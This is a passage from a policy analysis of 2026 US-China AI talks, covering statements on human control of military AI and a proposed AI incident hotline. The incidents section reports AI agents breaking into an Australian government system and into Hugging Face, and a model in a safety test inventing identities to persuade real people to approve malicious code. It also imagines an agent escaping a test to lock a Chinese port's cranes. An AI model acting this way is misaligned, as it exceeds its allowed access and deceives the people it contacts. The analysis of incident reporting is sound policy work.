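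The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, and the purposes in the two texts are otherwise the same, so the difference in wording is not evidence of a disagreement over substance. Researchers usually reserve the term for a machine far more capable than any human being, and a dialogue limited to such machines would leave out most present dangers. The name would matter in a treaty, where lawyers would have to define it, but these are two separate announcements, and each president can use the word he likes.

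The difference between "by" and "in" probably shows even less, since both fit a meeting at the expected Shenzhen summit. "Exchange" is harder to interpret because it could mean a formal session of officials or a conversation between presidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a news flash on the agreement, instead has "next round", which sounds more like a session. "Next" also implies that New York counted as the first exchange under the new arrangement.

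All of this wording stays on the bottom step of the scale. The governments promised to meet and to "exchange views", which is less than exchanging information, because an official can state a view without revealing anything. Only the incident channel suggests a higher step, notification. Although the dialogue now has a name and had a deadline for its next exchange, which is more than Biden and Xi announced in 2023, the governments have made the same kind of promise as they did then.

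### Shenzhen and the November exchange

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the Chinese department in charge but did not name it, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer held a video call on 6 November. The Chinese readout in CNR's *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026) contains a protest against recent American trade restrictions but nothing on AI.

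Bessent raised expectations again in his New York speech on 10 November. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. This would be on the second step of the scale, the exchange of information. But it was only Bessent's expectation, and neither September text includes it.

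Trump and Xi met on 19 November on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The meeting lasted an hour and covered the whole relationship, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). According to the Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump listed super intelligence, after farm goods and energy, as a field for closer cooperation. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026). The next day Bessent reported the understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

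The public record contains no mention of a separate session of the dialogue in November. None appears in Beijing's readout or in reports of Bessent's interview after the trip. He Lifeng attended the two presidents' meeting and Bessent had travelled to Shenzhen, so they could easily have talked about AI on the sidelines. Officials may also have met later in the month without announcing it.

Whether the governments kept their promise therefore depends on what they meant by an "exchange". The Korea Times suggested in September that the word referred to the presidents' meeting, in which case they kept the promise on 19 November. But after the New York talks, Bessent had spoken of senior officials meeting in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and the incident channel. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether those officials met. A published date and list of participants would settle the question.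 China's commerce ministry did publish the date of the Board of Trade's first meeting, held by video on 13 November.

### Why finance officials lead

Both governments had clear reasons to leave the AI talks in the economic channel. Bessent and He Lifeng already met and called each other often, and each had his president's confidence. In September the two presidents formally endorsed the channel's results and ordered officials to carry them out. A new AI dialogue in another ministry would have needed months to get the same attention from the presidents. As a vice premier, He Lifeng can also summon ministries that the foreign ministry's North America department could only invite.

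In Geneva the Americans tried to keep chips out of the talks, but chips are a normal subject in the economic channel. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the talks should leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, and should remain a modest exchange of technical practice without negotiation. That is harder when the officials who discuss AI safety must also settle tariffs and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Bessent also cannot do much about chips himself, because the Commerce Department writes the export rules. AsiaOne reported that he had voiced differences with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, before playing them down in November.

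### Missing offices and distrust

A common explanation for the poor results is that the two countries distrust each other too much. Another is that they lack the offices and people to carry a technical discussion from one meeting to the next. The Asia Society's "expertise-authority gap" is a version of this second explanation. None of the people who led the delegations in Geneva led the talks in New York. Both leaders of the American delegation in Geneva had left the government, and one of their posts no longer existed. If officials leave before they can plan the next meeting, each round starts again with introductions and definitions.

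The Board of Trade's record offers some support for this view. Trump and Xi chartered the board at the summit where they agreed to talk about AI. By late November it had held a meeting, planned another for its agricultural working group, and had the specific task of cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The same two governments, with the same reasons to distrust each other, had no comparable results on AI.

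But the Board handles goods that both sides regard as non-sensitive, so it needs less trust. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group in Washington, made a similar point to Ng when he called farm trade fairly simple to advance compared with AI and chip controls. The timing of the gap after Geneva also counts against a purely bureaucratic explanation. Chhabra and his colleagues largely remained in place for the rest of 2024 but did not get a second round. In 2026, the two presidents agreed on new talks within weeks of a shared alarm, even though the American envoy's office no longer existed.

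Whether the two sides meet seems to depend on political will, and how much they get done seems to depend on staff. Adding experts to the Treasury's team would be cheap and would probably help with terms and testing methods. But strong distrust would return as soon as someone asked for test results.

### The case for talking

Officials who meet regularly learn things about the other side that are hard to get from published documents, such as which agency actually makes the decisions, what its officials fear, and whether both sides use the same words to mean the same things. A warning about an "AI incident" could be misunderstood if the receiving government uses that term for something else.

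Xiao Qian's proposals are about right for this purpose. She calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, and suggests technical exchanges on evaluating models, a dialogue on terminology, and joint or parallel exercises. In a parallel exercise, each government could work through the same imaginary accident on its own, and the two could then compare their conclusions. American officials would learn how their Chinese counterparts interpreted the event, and neither side would have to show the other a model.

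The other main argument is that both governments lose if AI helps a terrorist group make a biological weapon. Xiao's centre, Tsinghua CISS, warns that even individuals could gain capabilities once limited to advanced state laboratories. Sharing safety methods with an adversary also has a precedent. In the early 1960s, American officials spoke publicly about the locks they were putting on nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install its own. Locks on Soviet weapons would also protect Americans, by preventing a rogue officer from firing one.

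Washington and Beijing may both want to keep strong AI models away from criminals and still disagree about how to do it. Many leading Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download and run them, and Beijing offers AI to developing countries as something to share. In July 2026 it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries. A rule that kept strong models away from criminals would weaken Beijing's offer. Open models also have defensive uses. When OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Roytburg reports, safeguards on closed American models blocked Hugging Face's staff from using them for defence, so the staff used an open Chinese model instead.

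### The case against

Critics in each country suspect that the other will gain more from the talks. American critics worry that Chinese officials will pick up useful information or trade their cooperation for chips.

The worry that talks could reveal sensitive information has some basis. A method for checking whether a model can attack a power grid can also be used to measure progress towards building one that can. And if American experts said which tests their safeguards had failed, they would reveal the safeguards' weaknesses. But the two sides can compare methods without sharing results, and researchers already publish a good deal about these methods. The dialogue as announced covers only an exchange of views. The risk would grow if it moved on to the exchanges that Bessent expects, and someone with technical training should then decide beforehand what the delegation may disclose.

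Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg, but the talks do not seem to have led to any so far. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power remotely. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne. He added that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while China tries to build its own chips.

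This is good evidence that Washington did not offer China chips in exchange for the dialogue in 2026, since a president who wanted to reward China for talking about AI would be very unlikely to have tightened the rules that week. A bargain is still possible later, and the presidents' meeting in Miami in mid-December is an obvious occasion for one.

*中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), a China Daily editorial from a few days before the new restrictions, supports the dialogue but sees a contradiction in the United States calling for cooperation on AI while limiting high-technology exports to China. Asia Times quotes a Chinese critic named Chen, who predicted that Washington would give up nothing on technology. He said its friendliness was a tactic for the midterm elections in early November, and that its policy of containment would become more obvious afterward. The chip restrictions came less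 than two weeks after the vote, which fits his prediction, though Trump's trip to Shenzhen and his call there for more cooperation fit it less well.

Asked about the understanding on military decisions, Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition". The distinction makes sense, because two rivals can both want to avoid an accident. But Beijing has no reason to accept it as long as chips are what it wants most, and it has protested about American restrictions both in Geneva and in the economic channel that now handles AI.

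The more serious objection is that the talks restrain nobody. On this view, companies in both countries keep building stronger models while the two governments cite the dialogue as proof that they are dealing with the danger. Trump lent this objection weight in September when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

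Defenders of the talks can reply that exchanging views and warnings was never supposed to slow anyone down. A government can warn another of an accident without regulating its own companies, and it can compare testing methods without making the tests compulsory. Trump's position also allows for some enforcement, since his remark about the Department of Justice suggests that he would punish companies after harm has occurred. Bessent likewise blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack.

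That reply works for accidents but less well for misuse by criminals and terrorists, the danger Bessent put first in May, because prosecution comes too late to stop a model from spreading. If American negotiators want Beijing to keep Chinese developers from releasing dangerous models, Chinese negotiators will ask what Washington requires of American developers. At present, testing before release is voluntary in the United States. Trump would then have to choose between his objection to guardrails and what his government says it most wants from the talks.

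## The statements that humans must decide on the use of force

Washington and Beijing have promised each other very little about how companies build AI, and somewhat more about how armed forces use it. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had reached a wider agreement, covering major military actions of any kind. The wider agreement could matter more, but the interview is the only public evidence for it, whereas the 2024 agreement is well documented.

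### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

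Beijing published the nuclear sentence too, so there is little doubt that both sides accepted it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued two accounts within four hours. The main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear sentence but omits the one on military AI. A spokesperson's longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), includes both and lists them among the "common understandings". The omission probably means little, since the ministry included the military AI sentence in the later account.

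The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI. Reporters added AI, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt did in the first line of *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Their reading is fair, because the sentence comes in a paragraph about AI and Sullivan explained it to reporters that way. Taken literally, though, the sentence would also rule out a crude automatic trigger with no AI in it. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the warnings and advice a leader receives beforehand.

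### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described the second agreement to CNBC on 20 November 2026. AsiaOne quotes him putting it in three different ways:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version covers every military decision the software makes, while the other two cover only major actions, and the last covers only how an operation starts. Bessent counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements, but the White House does not appear to have published its wording. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

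The Chinese readout does not confirm it. Both Xinhua's English version and the fuller Chinese text by 杨 and 王 include Xi's general remark about keeping AI under human control, but neither mentions military decisions. According to Xinhua, Xi used almost the same words at the White House in September, so the remark does not show that he accepted anything new in Shenzhen.

Xi may still have agreed. Readouts leave out a lot, and Beijing may not want to publish a commitment about the PLA. It is also possible that Trump raised military AI, Xi answered with his usual formula, and the Americans took this as agreement.

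Trump and Xi could have put the point in writing that day in their joint declaration with Vladimir Putin of Russia. Croucher's summary of the declaration in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) lists United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the limits of international courts and the old statement that nobody can win a nuclear war, but not human control of weapons. Trump may not have wanted another text about AI, since he also rejected global regulation of the technology that day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

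### What "human control" can mean

Suppose an air force wants to destroy twenty radar stations and uses AI to help. People could control the attack in at least four ways:

- Strike approval: an officer examines each target and authorises each attack.
- Operation approval: a commander authorises the whole attack, and the software chooses the timing, the weapons and perhaps the targets.
- Veto: the software goes ahead unless a person who is watching stops it.
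- Prior rules: people decide in advance what the software may attack, where and for how long, and nobody has to be watching when it fires.

Specialists often say that a human is "in the loop" when they must approve a strike and "on the loop" when they can veto it. Bessent said "involved", which could describe all four arrangements. The Lima wording is stricter, because a president whose only role was to write rules years earlier, or who had ten seconds to cancel a launch, could hardly claim to control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

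### Four cases

| Case | Lima | Shenzhen, as Bessent reported it |
|---|---|---|
| AI early-warning alert | Covers the decision to launch, but not the alert | The same |
| Software that ranks targets | Does not cover conventional targets | Requires a person somewhere in the decision |
| Drone swarm released by an officer | Does not cover it | Depends on which of Bessent's versions counts |
| Automatic missile defence | Does not cover it | Probably does not cover it |

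If early-warning software detected missiles heading for the United States, the president would still decide whether to fire back, so Washington would be keeping to both statements. But a missile from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and the president might have ten minutes or less to decide and could not personally check the alert. Human control at that point gives little protection against a false alarm unless other people have already checked the alert.

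In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. The Lima sentence doesn't mention informing those decisions. This gap matters for China too because, according to the Pentagon's annual reports on the PLA, the Chinese military is working towards being able to launch on warning, before incoming warheads land.

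Software that ranks targets is a decision-support system, because a commander makes the final choice. The Lima statement would apply only if the commander were choosing whether to use nuclear weapons, and even then it would cover only that choice. With conventional weapons, a commander who picks a target from the list satisfies Bessent's versions, even after looking at it for only a few seconds.

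A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with each other without a pilot for each one. An officer might release a hundred of them to find and attack ships. This satisfies Bessent's version about launching, since a human launched the operation. Under his broadest version, a person should be involved each time the drones pick a ship, unless releasing them counts as involvement. His other version depends on whether the attack is "major", which nobody has defined. The same software could sink a patrol boat, which might not be major, or an aircraft carrier, which surely would be.

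Some missile defences have to be automatic because people react too slowly. The American Phalanx gun, which many warships carry, can detect an incoming missile, track it and fire without a further order. Bessent's broadest version would forbid this if read strictly. But no navy would give up the gun, and shooting down a missile is presumably not a "major military action".

Such systems can still make fatal mistakes. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews had a veto, but the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that the army had trained the crews to trust the software. A similar mistake near Taiwan could kill Chinese pilots, and neither statement would do much to prevent it.

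### The school in Minab

American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as Newsweek reported in November in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released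 its findings by 26 November.

These accounts do not necessarily conflict. If an old file still listed the building as a military site, the software may have worked as designed, and a careful officer might have made the same mistake. The officials who complained about relying too much on AI were criticizing how people used it.

A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not by itself rule out real review. Fifty officers sharing the work would have had more than an hour for each target, and planners may have examined many of them before the war. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell how long anyone spent on the school or what information that person saw.

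If an officer did approve the strike, it would have satisfied all three of Bessent's versions of the Shenzhen understanding, and even the requirement of strike approval, the most demanding of the four kinds of control. The Lima statement does not apply because the weapons were conventional.

In another case, a human check worked. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, CNN reported in September that American forces had been about to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer looked into the intelligence report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. A human analyst had been involved from the start, but the boarding was prevented because a second person had the time, and enough doubt, to ask where the report came from.

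### Why outsiders cannot check

Neither government has offered a way to verify these statements, and it would be hard to design one. Whether a human approves a strike depends on software and procedures inside a military network that is closed off from the public internet. As with data centres, satellites are little help, because a missile battery looks the same from above whether an officer or a program gives the order to fire.

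Inspections would solve only part of the problem. A government could show inspectors a system that requires human approval and change the setting after they left. Few armed forces would hand over the source code, because an enemy who obtained it could look for ways to defeat the system. Records of who approved what might help after an accident, though the government under suspicion would be keeping them. Even complete and accurate records would not show whether an officer who pressed a button after 40 seconds had thought about the decision.

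The United States is also more open about its military than China is. Chinese officials can read American defence laws and directives, follow congressional hearings and learn about failures from the American press. American officials have far less of this kind of material on the PLA.

Verification matters less where a government has its own reasons to comply. No president wants a machine to start a nuclear war without his approval. Chinese defence white papers place the country's nuclear forces under the direct command of the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and a party so concerned with controlling its army is unlikely to let software make the decision. With conventional drones, governments have an incentive to allow attacks without human control, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish the attack alone is then much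 more valuable.

### The dispute over their value

Critics can say the statements forbid only what neither government meant to do. The American record supports that criticism in the case of Lima. The Nuclear Posture Review was already two years old, and three weeks before the meeting, the Biden administration had barred agencies from using AI to take humans out of the loop in nuclear decisions. Sullivan more or less conceded the point when he told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

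Sullivan defended the statement by saying that "you need to start somewhere". He thought it would be dangerous in the long term if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on almost nothing about nuclear weapons or AI, and he hoped later talks could build on a simple principle.

There is some evidence that accepting the principle was a concession for Beijing. In September 2024, at a conference in Seoul on military AI, about 60 countries, but not China, endorsed a text that called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. Two months later, Xi accepted a small joint commitment in the shorter Lima sentence. When a reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its position, Sullivan replied only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did. The narrower wording probably made the sentence easier for China to accept,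 and perhaps China preferred a deal with Washington to a text that others had drafted.

Defenders also argue that such a statement helps officials at home, because an American lawyer or a Chinese staff officer who objects to a plan for automating part of a nuclear launch can cite their president's commitment. In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The provision is consistent with this argument, but Congress would probably have passed it without the Lima statement, since work on that year's defence bill had begun long before the Lima meeting.

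The Lima statement has at least outlasted Biden's presidency. CCTV was still citing both Lima sentences in October 2026 as positions of the two presidents, although Sullivan had admitted that he had no assurance Trump would honour the statement, and Trump's officials had let the AI dialogue lapse. On that evidence, the statement is a modest success. It commits both countries to a rule that each has good reason to keep, and it gives their diplomats an agreed sentence to start from.

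The Shenzhen understanding is harder to defend, because it would forbid a great deal if read strictly and almost nothing if read loosely. Existing policy on both sides favours the loose reading. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a human to approve each strike. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China described the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable by five features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. A swarm with a working off switch would not fit that description. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, has ordered American forces to become "AI-first". Bessent's remarks to CNBC are unlikely to lead either military to cancel a drone programme.

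Beijing could make the understanding more useful just by publishing its own version, even a vague one, because officials could then argue about what "major" means. The obvious next step on nuclear weapons is to extend the Lima sentence to the information on which a leader bases a decision. Washington already has that rule, so the difficulty is persuading Beijing. The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen would be a natural place to try. But they set no timetable for it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said their declaration would not force any country to comply.

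## The channel for warning of AI incidents

By early December 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing appeared to have announced that the AI incident channel was working. They had not published what counts as an incident, who would answer a call, or what should happen afterwards. Until they settle those points, an official with bad news to report has good reasons not to call.

### From the proposal to Bessent's speech

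Bessent announced the American proposal on 20 September, after talks with He Lifeng in New York. He called it a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). He presented it as a way to communicate rather than a treaty, and Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on chips, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The Chinese trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad". Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the idea.

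Beijing accepted within days. Both governments' September texts record an agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents but give no further detail. Yet in an interview published on 3 October, Bessent said he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He may have been speaking loosely, but more likely the presidents had approved the idea and left officials to work out how the channel would operate.

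His speech of 10 November fits that explanation. *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports him saying that the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, Xinhua, 2026) covers the same dinner and mentions the AI dialogue but not the channel. The omission is only weak evidence that Beijing is reluctant, since the article is mostly about friendly remarks and the Chinese government had already listed the channel in September.

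The first hotline between Washington and Moscow gives some idea of how long it takes to set up such a channel. The Stanley Center (2020) recounts that the Soviet Union accepted the proposal on 5 April 1963, that the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June, and that the teletype link began working on 30 August, ten weeks after the signing. About ten weeks have now passed since the September agreement on AI, and Washington and Beijing have not published a text to sign.

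The United States and China have also not settled on which incidents should trigger a warning. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security, the official texts mention only "incidents", and in November he spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. The November wording is hard to apply to open models. If a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital, Beijing may no longer regard the model as its own and may not know about the attack.

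EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. The only indication of how quickly warnings should be sent is that they should be prompt. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the arrangement is voluntary and has no enforcement or verification. It falls short of a promise to notify, because a government can set up the channel without ever using it.

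### The incidents of 2026

Several AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, got into other people's systems in 2026. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI's models also attacked Hugging Face the same summer.

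*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that in July, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. The institute had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off. It says no harm resulted.

In a different sort of accident, a Chinese model, Kimi, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, an American company, according to Brown. Bessent thinks this helped persuade Beijing that AI was more powerful than it had realised.

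None of these incidents came close to causing a crisis between the two countries. The Australian incident is the clearest example of what a warning might concern, because a company's model entered a foreign government's system without anyone ordering it to. If the system had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might well have suspected American intelligence. The Kimi case shows that the country whose model fails may be the last to find out, so a useful channel would carry tips and questions as well as warnings.

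In the Australian case the company ran the exercise, and in the British case a public institute did. A government can't warn another government about an incident until it hears about it from the laboratory, so any delay in that reporting also delays the warning.

### What a warning line must specify

The designers of the 1963 hotline wanted exchanges that were quick, reliable, secure, accurate and authoritative, according to the Stanley Center. A line for accidents also needs rules about when to use it. The best-known rules of this kind are in the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention that September, and both the United States and China later joined.

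| Element | 1986 nuclear convention | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A radioactive release that could affect safety in another state | "Incidents", or serious ones according to Bessent |
| Sender | The state responsible for the site, even if a company runs it | Either government; the office is not public |
| Receiver | Affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), directly or through the agency | The other government; the office is not public |
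| Content | Time, place, nature, likely cause, size of the release, protective steps | Not public |
| Authentication | Contact points that states name in advance | Not public |
| Time limit | "Forthwith" | Promptly, according to Bessent |
| Duty to reply | The sender must answer further questions as far as it reasonably can | Not public |
| Confidentiality | Receivers may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence | Not public |

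It is harder to define what should trigger a warning for AI than for radiation, which instruments can measure. The two governments would be reporting cyber incidents constantly if they had to warn each other of every intrusion by an AI agent, but they would probably never use the channel if it were reserved for national emergencies. A sensible middle course is to list critical systems, such as power grids, ports, hospitals, banks and nuclear command networks, and to require a warning when an AI system enters or disables one of them without its operator's orders.

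Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recommends the 1971 American-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents as a model. It required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The word "unexplained" is worth copying because it lets a government call before it knows the cause. Ruhl also suggests that an AI agreement could cover notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Neither the U.S. nor China is likely to accept that soon, since it would reveal much more than an accident report.

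Authentication matters more than it did in 1963 because software can now imitate an official's voice. Written messages authenticated by codes that the two offices exchanged beforehand are safer than a telephone call.

The duty to reply needs two deadlines, one for confirming that a message has arrived and a later one for the substantive answer. According to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that Chinese officials prefer to stay silent towards the Americans until their leaders have chosen a response, which may take days. A duty officer could still confirm receipt within minutes if the rules said that doing so did not count as an admission.

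### How governments used earlier lines

The nuclear convention works fairly well when everyone can see the accident. Japan reported to the IAEA on the day the Fukushima disaster began in March 2011, although the agency's head flew to Tokyo a week later to ask for better information. But in the autumn of 2017, detectors across Europe picked up the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant, but Russia denied that there had been an accident and no state reported one to the IAEA. The amounts reaching other countries were harmless, so the convention may not have required a report. Still, the detectors let other governments notice that a release had gone unreported, and there is no equivalent for a runaway AI agent.

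The United States and Russia set up three links for cyber incidents in June 2013. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical data, the centres that already passed on arms-control notices would carry urgent questions, and a telephone line would connect the White House with Russia's Security Council. In October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the White House used the centres to warn Moscow not to interfere. American officials described the reply as noncommittal. Hackers did not disrupt the voting, but nobody can show that the warning was the reason.

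The 2015 hotline between the United States and China had a narrower purpose. Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking, and they created a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime with a hotline for stalled requests. The hotline was running in 2016, and officials promised in October 2017 to keep using it. The dialogue then lapsed, and there is no well-known case of either side using the hotline in a crisis.

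In 2016 the victim made the call, and the 2015 line was also mainly for governments that wanted something from the other side. Bessent describes an AI channel in which the side whose model caused the damage calls first, which is harder to ask of an official.

*Call Me, Maybe? Hotlines and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a study by Christian Ruhl for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, reports high uncertainty about whether hotlines work and little empirical evidence either way. Ruhl points out that most crisis messages are secret and that nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline. He thinks some hotlines did help. American and Soviet leaders used theirs to exchange messages during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

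### An agent shuts a port

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that looks for weak points in shipping software. The agent gets out onto the internet and locks the system that controls where cranes put containers at a Chinese port, where Chinese warships also take on supplies.

The port's operator reports the failure quickly, because Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber incident. Investigators, who know nothing about the test, see an intrusion from American IP addresses into a harbour that the navy uses.

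The company's engineers find out the next morning and tell their lawyers. The lawyers have less reason to hurry, because California's law on advanced AI, as passed in 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Someone must then persuade an official in Washington that the matter is serious and find out which office may contact Beijing. If nobody has settled the procedure in advance, this could easily take a day.

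In a good first message, the Americans would say when the intrusion happened, which accounts and addresses the agent used, when the company cut it off, how to unlock the cranes, and what they did not know. Baptista and Chen report that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed that a caller could describe an AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. On the first morning, the honest description would be "under investigation".

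The port's engineers could check the addresses against their own records, but records of what the agent did would not prove that nobody in Washington had ordered it. Giving the engineers the means to unlock the cranes would be more convincing, because a government that wanted the port shut would be unlikely to help open it.

The warning also has to reach the right people in China. If it stopped at He Lifeng's office, the port might reopen while a naval commander went on preparing for a second attack.

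### When a warning pays

A simple calculation helps show whether Washington would send the warning at all. Let q0 be the chance that the other side sees the incident as an attack if it gets no warning, and q1 the chance if it gets one. Let L be the loss to the country responsible if the other side does see it as an attack, and C the harm from disclosure, which might include lawsuits, embarrassment or revealing a weakness.

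Silence costs q0 × L on average, and a warning costs q1 × L + C. A state that wants the smaller cost therefore warns if

(q0 − q1)L > C.

The figures below are invented. Both columns have the same accident, the same possible loss and the same cost of disclosure.

| | Beijing largely believes warnings | Beijing mostly doubts them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misreading without a warning (q0) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
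| Chance of misreading with a warning (q1) | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Loss from a misreading (L) | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of disclosure (C) | 5 | 5 |
| Expected cost of silence | 20 | 20 |
| Expected cost of warning | 17 | 22 |
| Decision | Warn | Stay silent |

The break-even value of q1 is 0.15. The two columns differ only in how ready Beijing is to believe the warning, and that difference decides whether Washington uses the line. Better equipment helps only if it makes a warning more believable or gets it to Beijing before officials there have made up their minds.

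Governments can earn that belief by sending small warnings that turn out to be true. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue with regular meetings and a narrow scope, drawing on the maritime consultative agreement between the two militaries. At these meetings, officials could review past warnings and show that they were accurate. Confidentiality rules that protect the sender's secrets would also help. Even with a q1 of 0.17, a state would warn if these rules brought its loss from disclosure below 3.

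The same formula explains why some accidents would stay hidden. If Beijing would probably blame criminals for the port accident, q0 might be only 0.04. The sender of a warning would then gain 4 and lose 5, even if Beijing believed it completely. A warning could even make things worse by giving the victim a foreign suspect for the first time. So a voluntary line will mostly carry news that the other side was likely to discover anyway.

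The formula also leaves out the benefit to the port, which would reopen sooner if someone sent the unlocking method. A government that thinks only of its own losses has no reason to count that benefit. This is the best argument for a duty to warn, with some penalty if the other side later catches a government hiding an accident. Neither government has publicly proposed such a duty.

### Does the channel cover military systems?

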